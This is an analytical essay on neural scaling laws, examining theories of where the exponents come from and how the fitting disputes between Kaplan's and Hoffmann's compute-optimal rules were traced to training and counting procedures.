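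Michaud and colleagues first tested their idea on a task they built to fit it. Each input names one of 500 puzzles and supplies 100 random bits. The answer is whether three particular bits, different for each puzzle, contain an odd or even number of ones. The kth most common puzzle appears with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.4, so a = 0.4.

On each of 500 puzzles, a small network made no visible progress for a while and then improved abruptly. The jumps came at different times, and the average loss fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. This shows that many abrupt improvements can combine into a smooth scaling curve, at least for data with the right structure.

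The measured exponents matched the predictions less closely. For training steps, the team expected 0.29 and measured 0.45. They point out that rare puzzles took less time to learn than they had assumed, since learning time scaled as frequency to the power −0.81 rather than −1. But using this value in the derivation raises the prediction only to 0.35. The finite number of puzzles may account for some of the remaining gap, because error falls faster when few are left to learn. Even on a task where the researchers had chosen the puzzle frequencies themselves, the exponent depended on details of training that their model leaves out.

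### Looking for the steps in language models

To study real text, which isn't divided into puzzles, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million individual tokens. On some tokens the loss fell sharply at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that several skills, learned at different scales, help to predict each token in this larger group.

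That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because enough small jumps can look like any gradual curve. The sharp drops could also be noise that repeated runs would average away, since the team had only one trained model of each size. They concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation, and say their "riskiest assumption" is probably that everything models learn is discrete.

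They also searched for the skills directly. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, they calculated how training on each token would change the model's parameters, then grouped tokens with similar changes. Many of the groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continue a numerical sequence.

If these groups are skills, their sizes should fall with rank at the rate the theory requires. The team's measured model-size exponent of 0.083 implies a slope of −1.08 on logarithmic axes. They found a slope of −1.24 for the groups, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34 would imply −1.34, which fits just as well. On the puzzle task, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. The grouping therefore finds recognisable skills in a small model but gives almost no evidence about which power law they follow.

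*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites newer evidence for hidden jumps in learning. Kangaslahti and colleagues split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average conceals. Another cited study examined snapshots from training and found that models mastered component tasks before the tasks that combine them. This evidence makes stepwise learning more plausible for some abilities, but it doesn't establish that the whole loss is a sum of jumps. The finding about component tasks also counts against the original model's assumption that skills are independent.

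### Subtasks that improve together

The parts that add up to a scaling law don't have to be learned in sudden jumps. Song, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws*, treat neurons as a resource that a network divides among subtasks. They trained a network with 1,000 neurons to square a number, and added a penalty that pushed it to leave neurons unused. The error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of neurons still in use. They then gave the network two such tasks and weighted one more heavily. That task took a little over twice as many neurons as the other, and the ratio stayed about the same as the total grew.

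If every subtask keeps a fixed share of the neurons, doubling the network's width halves the error on each subtask, and so halves the total error. Song and colleagues assume that the number of parameters, N, grows as the cube of width, so the loss falls as N^(−1/3), an exponent close to Hoffmann's 0.34. This model doesn't require skills to be learned one after another, or a long tail of rare skills.

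Their evidence comes entirely from toy problems. The match with 0.34 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several quite different mechanisms can produce an exponent of one-third. Liu and Gore, for example, derive it from crowded dimensions.

### A power law made of exponentials

Linear models, which multiply their inputs by adjustable weights and add up the results, are simple enough to solve exactly. Their training data splits into independent components, each a direction in which the examples vary. Training shrinks the error in all components simultaneously and exponentially, but faster in the stronger ones.

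Suppose that component k has strength 1/k^1.5, that it contributes error in proportion to its strength, and that the network learns it at a rate equal to its strength. The total error after training time t is then the sum, over all k, of k^(−1.5) · e^(−t/k^1.5). Working this out for an endless list of components gives the following percentages of the initial error:

| Training time | Left in component 10 | Left in component 100 | Left in component 1,000 | Left in total |
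|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.2% | 90% | 99.7% | 14.7% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 37% | 97% | 6.8% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 73% | 3.2% |
| 100,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 4.2% | 1.5% |

Each component's error falls exponentially, but the total error follows a power law with exponent 1/3, falling by a factor of about 2.15 for every tenfold increase in time.

At time t, the network has nearly finished learning the components much stronger than 1/t and has barely started on those much weaker. The boundary is near component number t^(2/3). The components beyond it add up to an amount proportional to one over the square root of that number, which is t^(−1/3). In general, if the components beyond number k add up to an amount proportional to k^(−a), the exponent is a/(a+1). The quantization model gives the same exponent for data and training steps, so we can't tell from a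 measured exponent whether the learning was sudden or gradual.

The derivation also doesn't include the size or design of the network. The exponent changes when the same linear model is trained on data whose components weaken faster. The law may therefore come from the data rather than the network. Text and images have structure at every level of detail, with a few strong regularities and an apparently endless number of weak ones. Any network flexible enough to keep learning would learn the strong regularities first and then the weaker ones, and its design would mostly affect the height of the curve. This would explain why Hestness and colleagues found that better architectures lowered their curves without making them steeper.

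I think that conclusion goes too far, because the learning rule also affects the exponent. If training learned each component at a rate proportional to the square of its strength, the exponent in the table would be 1/6 instead of 1/3. Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Effective Frontiers* that deep linear networks favour common patterns at least that strongly. The analysis of superposition also includes a regime in which the frequencies of features hardly matter. The linear result shows how data can set an exponent, but finding out whether they do so in a transformer requires an experiment.

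### Many attempts at the same problems

Nobody can observe every component of a language model's loss separately, but the parts are easier to see when a model repeatedly attempts a fixed set of problems. Earlier studies let a language model try each problem many times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. The negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power law in the number of attempts. When most problems are solved, this quantity nearly equals the average failure rate.

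Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the failure rate on a single problem can't follow a power law. If the model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. With p at 1 per cent, that chance is 37 per cent after 100 attempts and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. They tested Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems and found that failure on each problem fell exponentially, while the average across problems followed a power law.

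The power law comes from the spread of difficulty across problems. If p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is exactly 1/(k+1), or 1 in 101 after 100 attempts. The easy problems are soon solved, so most remaining failures come from problems with p below about 1/k. Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). The exponent is therefore smaller when problems are more concentrated near zero.

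They also had a case where the power law failed. Another group had tried to get AI systems to comply with 159 harmful prompts by varying each prompt many times. For Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini, the averages followed power laws. For a small version of Meta's Llama 3, every prompt succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of very hard ones. Its average fell faster than any power law, although the curve for each prompt was exponential, as it was for the other systems. This shows that the average can change form even when the curves for individual prompts do not.

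This result concerns repeated attempts by a finished model, however, and the model learns nothing between them. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that training might work similarly, with the loss being a sum of terms that shrink at different rates until one power-law term dominates. But their formula already contains that term, so it doesn't explain where the power law comes from. They also suspect that the tail in their own data is partly artificial, because people design benchmarks to cover a range of difficulty and researchers are more likely to write about curves that follow a striking pattern.

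### One frontier for three resources

Zou and colleagues try to bring these models together. They rank patterns by frequency and picture a frontier that separates the patterns a network has learned from the rest. The reducible loss is the combined frequency of everything beyond the frontier, and more of any resource pushes the frontier outwards. In the notation used above:

| Resource | Position of the frontier grows as | Reducible loss falls as | Exponent for a = 0.5 |
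|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | N^γ | N^(−γa) | at most 0.50 |
| Data | D^(1/(a+1)) | D^(−a/(a+1)) | 0.33 |
| Training steps, τ | τ^(1/(β(a+1))) | τ^(−a/(β(a+1))) | 0.17 if β = 2 |

Here γ, which is at most 1, measures how efficiently a design turns parameters into learned patterns, and β measures how strongly training favours common patterns over rare ones. When both equal 1, the exponents match those of the quantization model. Zou and colleagues add that the scarcest resource largely determines the loss. They argue that Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams gave different advice because one analysis applies when training steps are scarce and the other when data is scarce.

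In the very simple experiments behind this, a two-layer network had to reproduce whichever of 1,000 tokens it received, and the researchers set the token frequencies. Across five settings, the measured data exponents ranged from 0.24 to 0.55, all within 0.03 of the predictions. The training-step results are less reliable, because the paper treats β as a constant of about 2 but its own estimates rise from 1.65 to 2.49 as rare tokens become rarer. The experiments were also designed so that learning one token would neither help nor hinder learning another, unlike in language.

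Zou and colleagues call scaling laws "statistical inevitabilities" of learning from data with a long tail. That is fair if the data has such a tail, but they assume that it does, as Michaud and colleagues did.

### Why data might have a long tail

In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) tries to derive it from percolation theory, the mathematics of random connections. Brill treats possible inputs as points on a huge grid and joins two neighbouring points if the same rule gives the right answer for both. Each connected cluster is then a subtask that a network can learn as a unit. Brill assumes that the joins are random, because a general-purpose learner's input format has no special relation to the structure of the task.

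When joins are rare, all the clusters are small, and when joins are common, one giant cluster takes up most of the grid. At the threshold between these cases, clusters come in every size, and their sizes follow a power law. If the grid has six or more dimensions, the size of the k-th largest cluster is proportional to 1/k², which is the distribution of skills that the quantization model requires, with a = 1. Above the threshold, the data form essentially one task, and scaling depends on how finely a network can approximate a single complicated function.

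If a = 1 and the individual subtasks are easy enough to learn, the data exponent should be 1/2. Both fits to DeepMind's runs gave lower values, which Brill takes to mean that language models could still use data more efficiently. The lower values could equally mean that the theory is wrong about language. The predicted parameter exponent is 1 if a network's useful capacity grows with its parameter count, or about 0.39 if it grows with its width. The 0.39 prediction is near the fitted values of 0.34 and 0.35, but the theory doesn't determine which conversion to use.

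Brill's simulations agree with the formulas, but they use a nearest-neighbour method on artificial clusters, not a neural network. The theory also doesn't explain why real data would be near the threshold. Brill suggests that people select such data because there is little to generalise from far below the threshold, and learning is too slow to be worthwhile far above it. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has yet checked it by looking for these clusters in real text.

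### Where the curve should bend

If a long tail of patterns produces the scaling curve, the curve should change when the tail runs out. If the list in the linear example stops at component 1,000, the error left at time 100 is 12.6 per cent instead of 14.7, but by time 100,000 it is about 0.01 per cent instead of 1.5. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, derive more generally that with a finite number of features, the late decline in error is exponential. This change would be hard to predict from the early points on the curve. Loss would reach its floor sooner than the power law predicted, and further scaling would then gain nothing.

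The order of learning matters as much. If a network learned M skills in random order instead of starting with the most useful, its expected error after n skills would be 1 − n/M of its initial value. The error would fall in a straight line, even though the skills and their frequencies were the same. Real networks don't learn in random order, but a curriculum that chooses when a network sees each kind of text could change the order, and so could skills that depend on one another.

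Changing the mix of data can alter the exponent too. Zhao and Ren separate how often a pattern occurs in training from how much it matters to the loss. If its frequency falls with rank as 1/k^r and its importance as 1/k^w, the data exponent is (w − 1)/r. When r and w are both 1.5, the exponent is 0.33. If a developer then collects more of the rare material but leaves the test unchanged, r might drop to 1.2 while w stays at 1.5. The exponent would rise to 0.42, and ten times the data would cut the loss by a factor of 2.6 instead of 2.2. Brill suggests that selecting data in a similar way could improve on current scaling curves, as do Zou and colleagues.

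### Whether a stable sum is a law

Someone could accept all of this and still call the relation a law, as people do with Boyle's law. They would have a good reason to, because the relation holds under many different assumptions about the individual steps. Zou and colleagues show that the exact shape of the learning curve for each pattern and the number of examples a pattern requires change only the coefficient, not the exponent. Michaud and colleagues find that a range of assumptions about the benefit of each skill gives a power law, or something very close to one.

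But the exponent depends on the length of the tail, the order of learning and the mix of training text, and developers deliberately change the last two. So I would call the relation a law for a fixed kind of data and training, and expect to have to remeasure it when either changes.

Forecasters may also want to know when a model will gain a particular skill, which the average loss doesn't show. Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating this from how often the skill helps the model predict its training text. If a skill helps once in a billion tokens and takes 1,000 examples to learn, a model needs about a trillion tokens to acquire it. A developer who added 1,000 examples to the training text could teach it far sooner, with little change in the average loss.

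## The case that they are only curves fitted to data

Liu and Gore trace the exponents to the network, and Michaud's team traces them to the text. Both assume that researchers have measured the exponents correctly, which isn't a safe assumption. Two leading laboratories measured how the best model size grows with compute, one in 2020 and the other in 2022. Each found a clean power law, but they gave incompatible advice about how much to enlarge models as compute grows.

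### Two rules for dividing compute

Kaplan's team at OpenAI found that the compute-optimal model size, the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed budget, grows as C^0.73. Since N × D has to equal C/6, the amount of text then grows only as C^0.27. Hoffmann's team at DeepMind found that both grow as about C^0.5. The gap between the rules widens quickly:

| Increase in compute | Parameters, 2020 rule | Tokens, 2020 rule | Parameters and tokens, 2022 rule |
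|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | × 5.4 | × 1.9 | × 3.2 each |
| 100 times | × 29 | × 3.5 | × 10 each |
| 1,000 times | × 155 | × 6.5 | × 32 each |

The 2020 rule sets the number of parameters, N, to 1.3 billion × (C / (8.64 × 10¹⁹))^0.73, where C is the number of operations used in training. For Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³ operations, the rule gives about 820 billion parameters, which leaves enough compute for only 120 billion tokens. DeepMind instead gave Chinchilla 70 billion parameters and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens.

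The 2020 rule influenced the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 and several later models, according to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, or fewer than two tokens per parameter. Taken literally, the rule would have made it about three times larger. The refitted version of DeepMind's formula implies that a model with about 40 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter could have reached the same loss with about 60 per cent of the compute. The smaller model would also have been much cheaper to run. This estimate is rough because the two laboratories used different text, but it suggests how much compute a wrong exponent can waste.

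### Tracing the gap to procedure

Hoffmann's team suspected that the cause was the learning rate, because the 2020 experiments had not matched its decline to the length of each run. Two groups investigated in 2024, and both found that the main causes were other factors.

Porian and colleagues trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text. They first imitated the 2020 procedure and then corrected it one step at a time. Each row below keeps the corrections above it, except that the last one goes back to a constant learning rate:

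| Procedure | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Variation the line explains, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 99.9% |
| Count the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 | 99.8% |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 | 99.3% |
| Match the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 99.8% |
| Tune the optimizer for each size | 0.52 | 0.50 | 99.7% |

The starting point is above 0.73 because the 2020 paper contains two versions of the rule. Kaplan's team measured 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 by correcting for batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each time its parameters are adjusted.

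The last layer of a language model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team left this layer out of both the parameter count and the compute, which lowered both figures by roughly 10 per cent for the larger models and roughly 90 per cent for the smallest. On a logarithmic plot of best model size against compute, the omission therefore moves the small models down and to the left by equal distances, which makes a line with a slope below 1 steeper.

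During warmup, the learning rate climbs from near zero to its full value. Kaplan's team gave every model a warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. For small budgets, that was about as much text as the best model should have trained on in total, or more. Models became competitive only after the warmup, so at small budgets the best choice was a smaller model trained on more text than it would otherwise have needed, which also steepened the line. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model one token of warmup per parameter.

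Matching the decline in learning rate to each run, as Hoffmann's team had proposed, moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. A mismatched decline raises the loss but hardly changes which model size is best.

The rest of the gap came from tuning. Kaplan's team had used batches of about half a million tokens at every model size, so the best small models were updated only a few hundred times. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimizer setting separately for each model size. The exponent fell to about 0.5, and the model size they predicted for Chinchilla's compute budget was within 15 per cent of its actual size.

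In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) assumed that DeepMind's formula was true and, with hardly any experiments, calculated what Kaplan's team would have seen. Kaplan's team had left embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, out of its 2020 parameter counts. Pearce and Song estimate that a model with N other parameters has about 47,491 × N^(1/3) embedding parameters. That is about 4.7 million for a model with 1 million other parameters, but only 47 million for a model with 1 billion. They simulated 20 models in Kaplan's size range, left out the embeddings and fitted a line. The exponent was 0.74 with DeepMind's published constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones, although the formula used in the simulation implies about 0.5.

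They also trained five models, each with under 5 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov later found much the same with networks of only two layers.

Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to counting, but in Porian's experiments correcting the counting closes less than half of it. The results differ partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain the figure of 0.73, from which Kaplan's team had already removed much of the effect of batch size.

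### What a straight line is worth

The last column of Porian's table shows why points lying on a straight line are not enough reason to trust a power law. The line with the wrong exponent, 0.84, explains 99.9 per cent of the variation, slightly more than the line with the right one. Porian's compute budgets span a factor of about 2,000, and on logarithmic axes that wide, an error of 20 per cent in a model's best size is barely visible.

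Pearce and Song show that if DeepMind's formula is right, the relation that Kaplan's team plotted isn't a power law. With the refitted constants, its slope is about 0.76 for the very smallest models, rises a little as the embeddings shrink to around half of the parameters, and then declines towards 0.51. Over the range that the team tested, the curve is straight enough to look like a power law with one exponent.

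The line would eventually have bent anyway because, as Porian and colleagues point out, the last layer becomes negligible in a large model, a fixed warmup becomes short compared with the run, and careless tuning does less harm. But developers were using the rule to choose the size of models they had not yet trained. The fit showed no sign of the distortions, because they all changed smoothly with size.

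The strongest evidence for the fitted-curve reading is that the 2020 rule failed when developers extended it to larger compute budgets, even though it had a good fit, a wide range and careful authors.

### The same runs with different constants

The work that corrected the 2020 rule also had a fitting problem. Hoffmann's team estimated the best split of compute between parameters and data in three ways. Two implied that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens per parameter. The third used the five-constant formula, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that its constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, more than three times the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

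Besiroglu's team read the loss of each run from the colour of its dot in DeepMind's plot, which limits the precision to about 0.01. When they fitted the same formula to these points, they got about 20 tokens per parameter, in agreement with the other two methods. The original fit had gone wrong for two reasons:

- The software that searched for the best constants stopped too early, because the team had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this.
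- The paper rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28. That sounds harmless, but for 100 billion tokens it inflates the data penalty by about 13 per cent.

The early stop also made the results look far more certain than they were. The DeepMind paper gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that a range that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had somewhat more than 400.

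The two sets of constants give similar losses for Chinchilla, but they part as the models grow:

| Training run | Loss, published constants | Loss, refitted constants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.937 | 1.974 | 0.037 |
| Ten times as much of both | 1.814 | 1.886 | 0.072 |
| Unlimited parameters and data | 1.690 | 1.817 | 0.127 |

With DeepMind's unrounded constants, the differences are 0.053, 0.080 and 0.124. Either way, the published formula predicts a loss of about 1.81 for a run with a hundred times Chinchilla's compute. The refitted formula puts the lowest possible loss at 1.82, so under it no amount of compute would reach 1.81.

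The refit also depends on which runs are included. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs that had very little data for their size and unusually high losses. Including them raises the floor to 1.89 and the data exponent from 0.37 to 0.45, and the formula then predicts a loss of about 2.01 for Chinchilla. Five points out of 245 can therefore move the floor, the supposed entropy of language, by more than half as much as the whole refit did. But the best model size still grows as C^0.51. The constants in the formula depend heavily on the fitting, while the recommended split between model size and data depends on it much less.

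### Leaving out the floor

Kaplan's team fitted its power laws to the total loss without a term for the irreducible part, which has a large effect on the exponent. If the true relation is L = E + A/N^a, where E is the irreducible loss, the slope of total loss on logarithmic axes equals the exponent a times the reducible share of the loss. For a model with a total loss of 3.6 and an irreducible loss of 1.8, that share is one half, so the slope is half the true exponent. As models improve, the reducible share shrinks and the line flattens.

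Barkeshli and colleagues checked this on six Pythia models. Leaving out the floor nearly halved the exponent for model size and made the average squared error of the fit almost ten times larger. They point out that Michaud's team fitted the same models without a floor. The exponent of 0.083 that Michaud's team compared with the sizes of its skill groups is therefore probably too low. Doubling it would change the predicted slope from −1.08 to about −1.17, somewhat closer to the measured −1.24, but the measurement is too uncertain for that to mean much.

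The same omission helps explain another disagreement between the two laboratories. Kaplan's team reported that loss falls as C^(−0.057) when a developer divides compute well. DeepMind's formula implies that the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.155), or C^(−0.178) with the refitted constants. Pearce and Song again simulated Kaplan's experiment from DeepMind's formula, fitting a power law with no floor, and got exponents of 0.066 and 0.069. Most of the gap between 0.057 and 0.178 comes from differences in whether the researchers subtracted a floor from the loss, which parameters they counted and how large their models were.

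Including a floor creates a different difficulty, because nobody has observed it and the fit has to infer it from how the curve bends.

### Rival formulas

A power law isn't the only formula that can match a smooth, flattening curve. Take Kaplan's relation between parameters and loss, and let x be the number of tenfold increases above a million parameters. The parabola L = 4.02 − 0.70x + 0.05x² has no theory behind it at all, yet over a thousandfold range it stays within about 0.01 of the power law:

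| Parameters | Power law | Parabola |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| 10 million | 3.37 | 3.37 |
| 100 million | 2.83 | 2.82 |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 2.37 |
| 100 billion | 1.67 | 1.77 |
| 1 trillion | 1.41 | 1.62 |
| 10 trillion | 1.18 | 1.57 |

An experimenter with models of up to a billion parameters and a measurement error of 0.01 could hardly tell which of the two curves fits better. At a trillion parameters, the curves differ by 0.2. Beyond 10 trillion, the parabola turns upwards. Nobody would believe that, but their objection would come from what they think they know about learning rather than from the data up to a billion parameters.

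The "broken" neural scaling laws that Caballero and colleagues proposed in 2023 are more serious rivals to a single power law. Their exponent can change from one range of scale to another. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) includes them in its survey of more than 50 studies. A broken law can describe a bend that has already appeared in the data. But if the bend lies beyond the largest training run, the broken and unbroken formulas match at every scale tested, and more careful fitting cannot tell them apart.

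Barkeshli and colleagues tested how well the five-constant formula predicts results within the tested range. They fitted several methods to a random 80 per cent of the recovered DeepMind runs and used them to predict the rest. A small neural network and another general-purpose method, neither of which assumes a power law, each had about half the formula's average squared error. The team also fitted a separate curve in D for each model size. Apart from two extreme values, the data exponents of these curves ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.6 and averaged 0.41. If that variation is real, no single data exponent describes even DeepMind's models, and Liu and Gore's one-third is at best an approximation.

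That may be too hasty. Each separate curve has three constants fitted to only a few runs, so some of the spread must be noise. A random split also tests how well a method predicts results between known runs, which is easier than predicting results beyond them. There is no particular reason to expect a general-purpose method to be right about a model a hundred times larger, so its lower error is a reason to doubt the formula but not to extrapolate without one.

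Barkeshli and colleagues also compared the power law, one variable at a time, with an exponential decline towards a floor. In nearly all of their experiments, the power law's error was between a fifth and a hundredth of the exponential's. This rules out the exponential, but it was a weak alternative because it flattens very abruptly.

### One formula with many good fits

Even if everyone agreed on the five-constant formula, the training runs might not determine its constants well enough for a forecast. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, tested this on four real sets of runs, including the recovered DeepMind data and runs from Meta's Llama 3. They fitted the formula with the usual software and noted its error. They then searched for constants that fitted the runs at least as well but gave the highest or lowest predictions at 300 times the largest compute in the set.

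The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between these fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on which of the four data sets was used. The search could have missed more extreme fits, so the true ranges may be wider.

One possible reply is that the usual software fails to find the best fit, as happened in DeepMind's case. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore wrote a search that is guaranteed not to miss it. The search divides the possible constants into boxes and calculates a lower limit on the error of any fit inside each box. This is easy because, after a change of variables, raising any constant raises every predicted loss, so two opposite corners of a box give the lowest and highest predictions for everything inside it. The search discards boxes that can't contain the best fit, splits the others and repeats. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that the usual fits had errors between 2 and 180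 per cent above the minimum.

Better software would narrow the ranges, and it is easy to do "at least as well" as a fit whose error is 180 per cent above the minimum. But better software wouldn't remove the problem. On a set of artificial runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits within 1 per cent of the best possible error that gave compute requirements differing by a factor of about 75.

Differences in compute do look larger than the corresponding differences in loss. When the refitted DeepMind formula puts the reducible loss at 0.07, lowering the loss by another 0.01 takes about 2.4 times the compute. This matters little to a forecaster who only wants to predict the loss, but it matters a lot to a company deciding how many chips to buy.

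If Liu and Gore's theory is correct and both exponents are one-third, only the floor and two coefficients remain to be fitted, and many of the conflicting fits could be ruled out. If the theory is wrong, fixing the exponents would produce a narrow range that misses the true value. The data can't settle which is the case, so those who see the formula as only a fitted curve require a successful prediction at a much larger scale before they trust it. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 was one, but few others are public.

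### Why the advice on the split holds up

The sceptical case is weaker against the rule that N and D should grow together. Besides the studies that reconcile the two laboratories' results, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested DeepMind's method and results under various perturbations and concluded that the guidance is robust.

Moderate departures from the rule do little harm, partly because the loss is almost flat around the best size. Under the refitted formula, doubling Chinchilla's parameters and halving its data would raise the loss by only 0.004. The 2020 rule's 820 billion parameters would be nearly 12 times too many and would raise the loss by about 0.06, which is as bad as losing roughly five-sixths of the compute. The 0.06 figure is probably an underestimate, because the refit had to leave out the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter.

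An engineer can therefore rely on the split between parameters and tokens without knowing the floor or the coefficients very accurately. Forecasting how far the loss will fall does require those constants, which the runs leave uncertain. Even the best split isn't known precisely. Besiroglu and colleagues find that for budgets of 10²⁶ operations and above, anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter is consistent with the DeepMind data.

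### How the other two readings explain the episode

Someone who thinks scaling relations are laws can say that both laboratories studied the same relation and the first measured it badly. Much of the evidence supports this. Once researchers correct the known faults, the exponent is close to 0.5 in DeepMind's models, Porian's models trained on two collections of text, Pearce and Song's tiny models, and two-layer networks. Liu and Gore's equal exponents also predict 0.5.

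The episode also justifies Kaplan's habit of looking for a fault in the training when losses depart from the expected curve, even though the fault here was partly his own team's. In Porian's experiments with tuned settings, the loss followed a power law with a floor, and the curve correctly predicted the loss of a run with about three times the compute of the others. The curves from the untuned experiments extrapolated badly. Porian and colleagues chose the settings that gave the lowest loss, whether or not the losses would form a neat curve, so the argument is not circular.

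However, a law for well-tuned models is useful only to people who know their models are well tuned. Kaplan's team noticed that its batches were too large for the small models and tried to correct for that, but it left the overlong warmup in place. Today's teams may be overlooking other faults. In preliminary results from Barkeshli and colleagues, who used a different scheme for setting initial weights and learning rates, the best model size grows only as about C^0.42. They also changed the batch size and the length of text the model reads at once, so the scheme may not be the cause. If it is, the rule of equal growth depends on a training convention too.

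If scaling laws are summaries, both laboratories can be right about their own models. The exponent reflects everything that happens during training, and in the 2020 procedure the warmup took up most or all of a small model's useful run. An exponent of 0.88 was a fair description of networks of that size trained that way. A summary should stop applying when the conditions it describes change, and this one did when the models grew and the warmup became a small part of the run.

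Zou and colleagues offer a more specific version, in which Kaplan's analysis applies when training steps are scarce and Hoffmann's when data is scarce. Porian's experiments partly support this, since the small models in the 2020 procedure did get very few steps. But when Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size and other optimizer settings while keeping the other 2020 practices, the exponent on RefinedWeb fell only from 0.84 to 0.72. Scarce steps can therefore explain at most about a third of the gap.

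The theories that derive the exponents from the text have more trouble, because Porian's models were all trained on the same text and the exponent for the best model size still moved from 0.84 to 0.50. Defenders can reply that the early figures were artefacts and that only the corrected one needs explaining. The quantization model can then be checked against that figure. Its data exponent is a/(a+1), where a is the parameter exponent, so the best model size should grow with compute as C^(1/(a+2)). With Hoffmann's a = 0.34, that is C^0.43, which is well below the 0.50 to 0.52 of Porian's tuned models but close to the preliminary 0.42.

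## What sets the exponents: tests that change the data or the model

One test is to train the same network on a different kind of text. If general mechanisms such as Softmax and crowded dimensions fix the exponents, only the coefficients should change, but if the exponents summarise what there is to learn, the exponents should change too. The experiments that traced the causes of the gap between Kaplan's rule and Hoffmann's can't distinguish between these explanations, because they varied the training procedure much more than the text.

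### An exponent calculated from the text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the data exponent from two measurements of the text. They propose that more data lets a model use words from further back. A word may depend on a name thirty words earlier, but a model can learn such distant links only after training on enough text to distinguish them from coincidence.

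The two measurements are themselves exponents, unrelated to earlier uses of the same letters:

- γ is the rate at which uncertainty falls with context. The lowest loss that any predictor could reach from the last n tokens alone approaches its limit as n^(−γ).
- β is the rate at which correlations fade with distance. For each distance n, the team compared how often every pair of tokens occurs n places apart with how often it would by chance. The strongest pattern in that table weakens as n^(−β).

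The data exponent then follows:

1. In a text of D tokens, the random error in the table is proportional to 1/√D.
2. A pattern at distance n stands out once n^(−β) exceeds that error, which takes an amount of text proportional to n^(2β).
3. A model trained on D tokens can therefore use context up to a horizon proportional to D^(1/(2β)).
4. The loss that it could still remove by looking further back is proportional to the horizon to the power −γ, which is D^(−γ/(2β)).

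The predicted data exponent is therefore γ/(2β). In TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, β is 0.88, so ten times as much text makes the horizon 3.7 times as long. Since γ is 0.325, the longer horizon cuts the reducible loss to 65 per cent of its earlier value.

The argument also assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context within its horizon well. Otherwise, errors in using that context would dominate the loss and lead to a smaller exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this in a TinyStories model for contexts of up to 12 tokens, and those errors fell faster than the predicted D^(−0.185).

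### How well trained models matched

The team trained transformers from scratch on subsets of TinyStories and of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Most of the models had about 98 million parameters, and the largest, trained on WikiText, had 600 million. At each dataset size, the team tuned the training settings, including the number of passes through the text, and checked whether a larger model did better. Data was therefore the main limit on the loss.

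| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, five smallest datasets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, all datasets fitted | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The agreement is good, especially since none of the formula's constants were fitted to the learning curve. On TinyStories, the measured exponent gradually falls below the prediction as the fit includes larger datasets. Cagnetta and colleagues expected some failure of this kind, because the horizon eventually approaches the longest context the model can process.

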